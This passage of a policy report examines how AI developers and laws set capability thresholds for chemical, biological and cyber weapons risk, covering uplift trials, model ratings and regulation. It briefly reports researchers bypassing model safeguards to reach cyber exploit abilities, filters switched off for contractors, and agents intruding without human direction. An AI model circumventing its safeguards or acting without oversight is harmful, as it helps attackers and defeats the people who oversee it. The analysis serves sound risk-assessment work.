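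Active Site's trial measured only what ordinary novices did with the models and skills they had in the summer of 2025. METR warns that such trials could underestimate the real-world danger, because users may learn to get more from a model and other companies may build better tools around it. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, and to think in advance about which results should trigger them.

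The survey by Parry and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a result might be. After the 2025 findings, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage at 0.2%, down from 0.3%. The definition includes laboratory accidents. For a hypothetical new trial in which 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate was 0.7%. These are opinions about a very rare event, and they vary widely among forecasters. But they are specific enough to help a developer decide, before the next trial starts, what completion rate would require stronger safeguards.

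## Known and novel weapons: Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two capability levels for biology. The lower level concerns help for beginners with known weapons, and the upper level concerns help for experts with new ones. Neither company has tied these levels to a number, such as a completion rate in a laboratory. In cyber, by contrast, a model moves up a level mostly by doing more of the attack itself.

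### How the four levels are worded

Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, as it does in cyber. The wording below comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Level | Who is helped | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Making or obtaining a known weapon and using it, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
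| CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, because the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats, through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human help |

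"Counterfactual assistance" means uplift. OpenAI expects a model at High to make known kinds of attack more frequent. At Critical, it is concerned about a threat as deadly and contagious as the worst agents on the US government's list, one that could kill millions and against which society has few defences.

The two companies' levels do not match exactly. CB-1 includes using the weapon, while High ends with creating it, so a model that helped a beginner with production but not release could be High without being CB-1. CB-2 requires the model to replace a rare specialist, while the first alternative in Critical requires only that it enable an expert to succeed. A model that made a good team much more likely to succeed, without replacing anyone, would stay below CB-2 but might reach Critical, depending on how one reads "enable". Only the second alternative in Critical is about automation, as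 the cyber levels are.

Levels worded this way can account for partial capabilities, because a model that supplies the one step a team is missing reaches the level even if it does only a small part of the work. This makes testing harder, because testers have to judge the model together with an imagined team.

### Tests that stand in for the whole

Each company tests parts of the work and infers the rest. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

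For CB-1, Anthropic relies partly on automated tests and has set a score for each test above which it considers the result notable. The table gives the results for Mythos 5 and for Mythos 5.1, whose card Anthropic published in September.

| Skill | Mark | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, first task | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a virus, second task | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
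| Answering virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety checks and would still work | 10 of 10 targets | 2 | 1 |

Mythos 5 was above the mark on two tests and below it on two, but Anthropic still treated it as CB-1. Anthropic had reasons to discount both failures. On the first planning task, Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.7, which had reached 0.82. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that the scoring rewarded. Applying the 0.80 mark mechanically would have meant rating the stronger model as less dangerous.

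A deeper problem with the DNA test is that its automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept ones that would not, and Anthropic plans to drop it. In June, a model had to get past every screening method for at least one target to count as "high concern" on this test. By September, Anthropic had changed the requirement to meeting every criterion for all ten targets.

Anthropic says it would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. Earlier, weaker models already had that rating, and experts who worked with Mythos 5 found it better than those models. The automated marks therefore had little chance of changing the result. A company can still use them to detect its first model to approach a level, but they are much less useful once every new model is presumed to have crossed it.

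### Why good answers may not make a good plan

A model that beats experts on single questions can still guide someone poorly through a long procedure, because mistakes accumulate, as they do in a long cyberattack. In a hypothetical example, a model with a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each step of a twelve-step procedure would have only a 28% chance of giving correct advice on all twelve.

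This calculation assumes that the user notices none of the mistakes. If the user catches half of them, the chance of a sound plan rises from 28% to 54%. If the user catches nine in ten, it rises to 89%. A model with a given score on a test of single questions could therefore be unreliable for a beginner and very useful to a specialist.

Anthropic's testers saw something similar with Mythos 5.1. It gave optimistic plans, with quantities that were guesses or were wrong by a factor of about ten. People who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, and the others carried them forward.

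A model may therefore not reach the levels in order. Both companies put help for novices below help for experts, but in June Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, and also that the model was near the border of CB-2. The lower level is easier to reach in one respect, because a known weapon is easier to make than a new one, but harder in another, because a novice is harder to help than an expert.

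### Safeguards without proof, in 2025

Both companies first applied their stronger biological safeguards without showing that a model had crossed the lower level. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required filters against help with weapons and better protection of the model's weights at the third "AI Safety Level", ASL-3. After testing Opus 4 with planning trials, expert questioning and several sets of biology problems, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that required ASL-3, so it released the model with those protections.

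OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution, about five months before it started planning for High in cyber. OpenAI was still following this practice in July 2026, when it wrote that it was "treating" all three sizes of GPT-5.6 as High in biological and chemical risk. It reserved the most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users.

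The Active Site laboratory trial ran that same summer, but its results came out only in February 2026. They might suggest that the companies acted too early, though they did not exclude a moderate effect. Acting early also meant that the filters blocked harmless questions from biologists, which is a real drawback but much easier to reverse than an attack.

A precaution also works only where the company applies it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models ran without the biological filters from May 2025 until April 2026. This gave outsiders access that the safeguards were meant to block. We can't tell from the number of chats how many involved biology, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone misused them.

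### Mythos 5 at the edge of CB-2

By June 2026 the question had become whether models crossed the upper level, CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of whom specialized in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a plan. Two of the three non-specialist biologists' teams did better than all three of the plant-disease specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Outside graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

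If Mythos 5 made a specialist unnecessary, it did what CB-2 describes, at least for planning. But the exercise had only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five, and all three non-specialist teams would finish ahead of the specialist teams one time in twenty. No team worked without AI, so the saving of 70 days is the graders' estimate. The non-specialist teams lacked knowledge of plant disease, which may be easier for a model to supply than whatever a weapons team lacks.

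Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On an unpublished problem that involved predicting how well RNA sequences would perform, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people whom a gene-therapy company had tested since 2018. It was also better than earlier models at ignoring misleading data when predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble. Several experts said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do.

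Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing the model below CB-2. The model rarely had ideas that experts considered new, and its judgment was poor. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway. In a separate trial, five three-person teams developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

The company also argued from experience that AI usually does worse in real work than in tests, and that people need considerable skill to get a model's best scientific work. Both points are plausible, and the novices in the laboratory trial illustrate the second. But they are awkward reasons for a rating because they apply to every good test result. A company that always discounts strong scores for these reasons needs some other kind of evidence that could change its mind.

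Anthropic had no laboratory results for the biological designs and couldn't say whether they would work. It listed this among the limitations, next to the model's weaknesses, but the lack of results doesn't show that the model was weak, since some of the designs might have worked.

### Close to the level, with some of the safeguards

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team developing a novel weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already replace top specialists in a few areas. These capabilities did not meet CB-2, which requires the model to substitute for the specialist, but they would have met a threshold defined as significant help to a well-resourced team.

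That wording was fairly new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the novel-weapons threshold among those changed since the previous report in February, and the June system card already used the changed version. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the threshold now covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help produce a new weapon. His objection has force, because a model might make a new weapon feasible by running through thousands of candidate designs, or by helping a team recover from failures faster, without resembling any particular specialist. In favour of the new wording, testers can at least try, by comparing teams, to observe whether a model can "substitute for an expert", while "significant help" could describe any good research tool.

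Anthropic applied extra safeguards anyway. The filters on Fable 5, the public version of the model, also blocked frontier research in biology, though vetted researchers could apply for fuller access. The filters blocked a lot of ordinary work too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work with both good and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

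Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security safeguards against theft unchanged. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not believe states were prioritizing such attempts. This risk matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1, because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, and the best-resourced of these work for states.

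Anthropic thus handled uncertainty differently at the two levels. When it is unsure whether a model has crossed CB-1, it rates the model as having crossed and applies all the safeguards that go with that rating. When it was unsure about CB-2, it found that the model had not crossed, but added safeguards of its own choosing. The ratings alone therefore don't show the change that Mythos 5 brought about.

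### The ratings in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic also placed later models below CB-2. It did so "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1, which was only modestly better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise in September with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams did slightly better. Their advantage was in technical details. For example, they noticed that some of the genes in a plan would work against one another, which the model had not pointed out. But the graders still could not reliably tell which plans the specialists had written, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model removes most of the advantage of specialist knowledge in this kind of planning, but eleven teams are too few to show whether a small advantage remains.

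Experts who tried to design harmful scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it as good as a knowledgeable colleague and the third gave it a 0, so a single expert's opinion is weak evidence for a rating. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's.

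Anthropic named two further weaknesses as disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's findings, an error only someone who knows the field would catch. It also drew up laboratory plans that ignored given limits, such as the available space and staff. The testers mostly used a version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects these faults were worse in that version than in the final model. That lowers confidence in the rule-out, because some of the weaknesses may be specific to the version tested.

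Three weeks later, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating and expanded filters, which its predecessor, Opus 5, had not needed. Abilities that Anthropic treated as exceptional in June had reached its second line of models by September.

Mythos 5.2, from November, is also below CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the card's results from two new exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of specialists. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. The June estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but that was for a different task, and these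 estimates are useful only for comparing models on the same exercise.

### What would move a model to the upper level

Anthropic has not said what score would put a model in CB-2, but its lists of weaknesses suggest what would be needed. Experts would have to report that the model supplied ideas they lacked and caught errors in a long plan before they did. Plans from non-specialists would have to be feasible as well as clever, and at 3 out of 10 they are still far from that. A few expert ratings of 4 would also be strong evidence, since that score is close to the definition of CB-2.

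Mowshowitz agrees with the November rating but doubts that this way of testing would detect a sudden advance beforehand. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining faults. His doubt is reasonable because Anthropic found that better prompting and software reduce some of these faults, although the models still lacked new ideas. A team that combined a model's broad knowledge with one imaginative scientist would rely less on the model for new ideas.

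The exercises that matter most for CB-2 are also slow and small. The independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that the finding depends heavily on tests that need many hours of expert work, and that the newest automated test for this level dated from May. More teams would help more than new kinds of test. With ten specialist and ten non-specialist teams working on the same problem, Anthropic could tell whether the specialists' advantage had disappeared or only shrunk. It could also have a laboratory build some of the harmless designs to test their feasibility, instead of relying on graders' opinions.

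A model meets the second alternative for OpenAI's Critical level if it completes the work without people when connected to equipment. It would not need to produce original ideas or give experts better advice, and a known, regulated threat is enough. The simulated laboratory workflow that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra is an early test of this ability. Success with harmless organisms on real automated equipment would be much stronger evidence, and it could come before any model has an idea that a specialist would call original.

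## Designing a toxic molecule and making one: the 2022 drug-discovery experiment

Anthropic and OpenAI each rate chemical and biological weapons together, but most of the published evidence behind their ratings comes from biology. The best-known result in chemistry predates both companies' levels. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a drug-design program had proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of the molecules, and specialists disagreed about how worrying it is to discover such candidates without completing any of the later steps.

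### A thought experiment that became a real one

The work began with a conference at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), the organisers invited the researchers to consider security concerns about new technology in chemistry and biology. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for medicines. The researchers started with a thought experiment and went on to run the company's own software. Co-authors from Spiez and King's College London helped write up the work.

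Urbina and his co-authors concluded that the danger was no longer science fiction. They wrote that their very small company was one of many hundreds using AI to design drugs, and asked how many of the others had even considered misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for the industry.

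Much of the attention went to the two numbers in the title of Suuberg (2022), *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. The 40,000 is a count of computer predictions. Nobody knows how many of the molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all.

A long list of suspected software flaws has the same weakness, but its entries are easier to check because a computer can run the program and see whether it crashes. To check a predicted molecule, someone has to make it and test it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate in a hundred is as toxic as predicted and also practical to produce and store. The list of 40,000 molecules would then contain 400 usable ones, but someone choosing at random would have to make about 100, on average, to find one.

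### From a design to a weapon

A sceptical reply, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), appeared within weeks. Its subtitle calls the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is the bottleneck argument again. States developed highly lethal chemicals decades ago, so finding a molecule wasn't the main difficulty for someone who wants a chemical weapon, and a program that supplies 40,000 more doesn't address the harder steps.

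The difficult steps come after the design stage. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning these weapons. In March 2026, a working group of its scientific advisory board published *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists what has historically held back illicit production. A producer needs the right starting materials, specialised equipment, suppliers, and know-how that comes only from experience, for example in troubleshooting and scaling up production. They must then keep the product stable and deliver it to its victims. Governments have more opportunities to intervene at these stages than at the design stage, because purchases and shipments leave traces and a calculation on a private computer may not.

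Using a toxic chemical effectively as a weapon is a separate obstacle from producing it. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members and access to hundreds of millions of dollars. It manufactured a nerve agent, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, even though the space was crowded and enclosed. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and money did not build a true weapon of mass destruction. One group's failure thirty years ago can't show how often others would fail.

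The sceptics' argument is weaker in two places, the first of which is novelty. Official lists of controlled chemicals cover particular substances and groups of substances, and the OPCW report warns that thousands of possible relatives of known agents fall outside the current controls and may be similarly lethal. The treaty still bans their use as weapons, since it covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. But inspectors and customs officers work largely from lists, so a new molecule could give an attacker an advantage that a listed one wouldn't.

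The second is that other AI programs now help chemists plan how to make a given compound. The advisers judge that these programs can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the work. The practical obstacles to carrying out a plan remain. But software now supplies some of the expertise once needed to get from discovery to production, so the 2022 experiment is a poor guide to everything AI can contribute.

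### What the OPCW's advisers recommend

The OPCW's advisers had been following the subject well before 2022. In 2012 they noted the growth of chemical databases, and in June 2022, three months after the paper by Urbina and colleagues, they held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. The working group on AI, which had 15 members from 14 countries, met throughout 2025. That May, the Director-General called AI a priority while urging the advisers to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). Member states' public statements have mostly been balanced. At their annual conference that November, for example, the Republic of Korea (2025) spoke of the "dual nature" of AI, which is also useful for peaceful chemistry and for checking compliance.

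The working group's most important warning concerns cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiments. The OPCW report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations of this kind. A customer who combined such a service with AI planning tools could in principle have a complex molecule made without handling the materials or owning any equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity.

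This matters for the sceptics' case, which relies on controls over materials. But a cloud laboratory also puts a company between the customer and the product that can check who its customers are, keep records and refuse jobs. The advisers therefore want more attention to controls on these platforms. According to a review they cite, the safety and security concerns are manageable if people remain accountable and the laboratories are well protected against hackers.

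The report makes 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, develop a list of warning signs that governments can use to recognise misuse, and study automated laboratories through practical exercises. The advisers also discuss testing models for dangerous abilities before release, an idea they take from proposals for biology. None of the recommendations sets a capability threshold or calls for an uplift trial, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI. The companies therefore still decide for themselves what level of chemical ability is too high.

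The advisers also want the OPCW to use AI to find chemicals of concern and gaps in the lists before an attacker does. Defenders search for software flaws for the same reason, and in both cases an attacker could use the findings until someone fixes the gaps or flaws. Changing an international list of chemicals requires agreement among governments, which is likely to take much longer than repairing software, so the OPCW would have to protect its findings for longer.

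### Why biology may be a poor guide to chemistry

OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but bases its joint rating on biological tests, because biological threats can be more severe. Unlike a chemical, an infectious agent can spread from person to person, so the worst biological attack would be far deadlier than the worst chemical one. Few chemical attacks by small groups could come close to causing what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

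The severity of biological attacks is a good reason to test biology first, but a model's biology score would predict how much it helps with chemistry only if the two fields presented similar obstacles, and experts doubt that they do. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained person can do the chemistry by following a recipe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on the pilot trial at Los Alamos, likewise states that the main barrier for untrained people in biology is often skill more than knowledge.

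If Danzig is right, written advice could help an attacker more in chemistry than in biology, and the modest results of the Active Site laboratory trial might lead a developer to underestimate the chemical danger. But a chemical doesn't multiply, so an attacker who wants a larger effect needs more of it, which requires more materials and equipment and creates more chances to get caught. AI does little to reduce any of these requirements or risks. Without measurements in chemistry, it is hard to say which difference matters more.

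### The one large chemical trial

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a large controlled trial that included chemistry but tested only written plans. The researchers, mainly from Amazon, worked with specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They gave each of 527 participants with a little scientific training a scenario involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In chemistry, 45 people planned with an unreleased AI model and 92 with only the internet. On a second day, 45 of the 92 revised their plans with the model's help. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

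An improvement counted as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. Only the radiological plans met that standard. In chemistry, the model did not improve the scientific content of the plans. It seemed to improve the operational side when people revised their plans, but not by enough to count as material.

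Even that small gain may not be due to AI. People often improve their work when they get a second day for it, and no group revised its plans without the model for comparison.

The finding of no scientific uplift also has limits. By a standard approximation, comparing groups of 45 and 92 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Gupta and colleagues also corrected for multiple comparisons, so the effect would have to be larger still to have the same chance of being detected. Requiring success in two comparisons makes a miss more likely, because if each had an independent 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, both would do so only 64% of the time. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from this model in planning a chemical attack, and weaker evidence against a moderate one.

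It is more useful for comparing the fields, because the researchers used the same model and the same method in each:

| Result for plans made with the model | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instruction rated at expert level or above | 69% | 19% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |
| Material uplift | No | No |

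The estimated chances are the lowest of several averages of the experts' opinions. They apply to the plans, not the model's contribution to them, so they don't show that the model helped more in chemistry. Each field also had different expert graders, and the chemists may have been more generous. Still, a developer that looked only at the biology column would have had a very different impression of the model's command of chemistry.

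The radiological result shows more clearly why one field should not be used to judge another. Of the four fields, biology showed the least concerning uplift and radiological weapons the most. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each field independently. Amazon added protections against the radiological risk before wider release, which it would have had no reason to do if it had used biology as its indicator for all four fields. When Amazon retested the model with these protections, it stayed below the thresholds.

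No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work in chemistry. Hong and colleagues showed that such a trial can be informative and safe in biology. An ethics board approved their plans, and outside security experts reviewed the risks of publishing. A chemistry trial could also give novices harmless tasks. Without one, nobody can say whether the gap between good plans and poor laboratory results is as wide in chemistry as in biology.

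### Chemistry inside the joint levels

For the lower level, the missing evidence currently makes little difference to ratings. Both companies already treat their leading models as able to help novices with known weapons, and the rating covers both biology and chemistry, so a chemical test could not raise it further. Chemical tests would matter for a developer whose model was approaching the level for the first time, because the model might become dangerous in chemistry first, and biological tests alone would not reveal that.

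Safeguards are a more immediate concern. The value of a joint rating depends on the safeguards it leads to, and companies often describe these in biological terms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same "biological safeguards" as its predecessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains the company's first High rating in the joint category only in terms of severe biological harm. The filters may well cover chemistry too, and Anthropic's do restrict toxicology, but a developer that measures only biology has less reason to notice if they cover chemistry badly.

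OpenAI's upper capability level, Critical, includes a criterion for production without human help that covers only biological threats. A model that produced a chemical weapon without human help would not meet it, although remote and automated chemistry is one of the developments that most concern the OPCW's advisers. The model could still reach Critical through the help it gives experts, but OpenAI's example of such help is also biological.

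Anthropic's upper level includes novel chemical weapons, but its tests also mostly cover biology. The system card for Mythos Preview devotes about a page to chemical risk, and the results it presents separately, from expert probing, uplift trials and automated tests, are all listed under biology. In the newest automated test for the upper level that the *Review of the CB Risk Determination* could identify, a model has to design RNA sequences. Chemists have probed Anthropic's models too, but the three who worked with Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply.

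Basic chemical tests are not hard to add. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, 1,273 on biology, and a test in which the model must recognise chemicals from pictures and judge whether a request about them is safe to answer. These tests measure knowledge and caution, and can't show whether anyone could make a weapon. A developer could at least use them to see whether its model's knowledge of chemistry had overtaken its knowledge of biology, at which point biological tests would no longer be a safe substitute for chemical ones.

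## Laws and proposals that single out one step of an attack

The companies chose where to set the thresholds described so far, and the laws that now cover the largest developers mostly leave that choice to them. But each law describes the harm it is meant to prevent, and the descriptions differ in how they treat the steps of an attack. None of the three main texts, from the European Union, California and New York, sets a capability threshold at a single step.

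### Automated discovery in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice drafted by independent experts describes one way to do this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing the rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

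The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, the risk that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The chapter gives examples of how a model could make attacks more damaging: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". The code therefore treats automated discovery as one way the risk can arise rather than as a risk in itself, so a model that finds flaws matters under the code only if it could contribute to large attacks.

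The entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also lists the steps, from design and development to acquisition, release and use. A developer has to consider whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, or increases the harm they could do, at any of these steps. Both entries give a regulator grounds to ask about each step, but neither sets a threshold for a model's ability at any step.

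Signatories have to decide that themselves. For each of the four risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model under assessment has not yet reached. They must also describe the safeguards that each tier calls for and estimate when their models will pass the next one. A developer could meet these requirements with separate tiers for discovery, exploit development and end-to-end attacks, or with tiers for end-to-end attacks alone. The requirement that tiers be measurable could become important, because Anthropic's cyber tiers and OpenAI's Critical level contain no numbers, and a strict regulator could ask what measurement would place a model in them.

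The code requires more than the American laws do after a model is assessed. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case the model improves after testing or the tests failed to draw out its full ability. If the risk is unacceptable, or they can foresee that it soon will be, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The code also has "trigger points", but these only prompt quick extra tests and depend on things like elapsed time or training compute, so they aren't separate triggers in the sense used here.

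### California's two standards

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with the "creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

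For weapons, then, it is enough for the model to help with one part of the work while people do the rest. Because of the word "or", help with release alone would count. It is less clear whether designing a toxic molecule on a computer, as in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, is already part of "creation".

The cyber clause applies only if the model acts with almost no human involvement. If a criminal asked a model for exploits, picked a hospital chain as the target and ran the attack personally, the clause probably wouldn't cover it, even if the model had done the hardest part. Anthropic was worried about roughly this situation with Mythos Preview. The intrusion into Hugging Face fits the clause better because no person directed the agents, although public accounts don't suggest damage anywhere near $1 billion.

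The law may have influenced how companies word their own thresholds. The upper cyber tier in the framework that Anthropic wrote for Senate Bill 53 also requires the model to work autonomously. A company that copies the legal definition will set its cyber threshold at completing an attack, even if its weapons threshold requires only help with one part of the process.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Tiers are therefore optional, as is any threshold for a single step. The developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.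 For models used internally, they must send summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Most of these incidents involve actual harm, so a test in which a model finds a thousand serious flaws would not count as an incident. The test might appear in the published assessments, but only if the developer's framework treats it as relevant.

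### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition of the harm it covered, but an amendment replaced it with California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

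The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on weapons and cyberattacks almost exactly, so it treats the two differently in the same way. It too lets developers set their own thresholds and makes tiers optional. The main differences from California's law are in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

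New York could also add to its rules more easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules. From 2028, the office in charge will also publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. Either the rules or the report could become a way to ask developers about single steps of an attack, though the act doesn't require this.

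| | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers or greater harm at any step from design to use | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, with discovery and exploits as examples | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Thresholds | The developer sets measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The developer sets thresholds, and tiers are optional |
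| When risk is too high | The developer may not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The developer must follow its own published framework |

The first two rows define risk by the kind of disaster a developer should consider. They don't set capability thresholds, which specify the level of ability at which the developer should act. An evaluator can't tell from "$1 billion in damage" how many exploits a model has to write, or how reliably. All three texts assign the developer the job of translating the definition of risk into a threshold.

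### An export order with no threshold behind it

In June 2026 the US government acted on a partial capability without using any of these laws. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its foreign employees in the United States. According to public reports summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a US company prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full cyber abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits.

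Anthropic said it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers worldwide. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) interpreted the order as putting automated discovery in the same regulatory category as weapons systems. That goes a little too far, because the reported concern also included exploits, and the order covered whole models rather than one ability. Still, the reports concerned steps of an attack, and none described a completed one.

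The government withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). During that time, the defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5 also lost access to it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the episode showed how few procedures exist for making such decisions deliberately and explaining them. It warns that a sudden jump in biological ability could provoke a similarly improvised response in biology, where danger is harder to measure.

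The episode supports setting triggers in advance, but it also shows one way they could go wrong. A government with a rule that read only "restrict models that can find and exploit zero-days" might have issued the same order with less hesitation, so deciding the response in advance matters as much as deciding the trigger.

### Proposals for earlier levels

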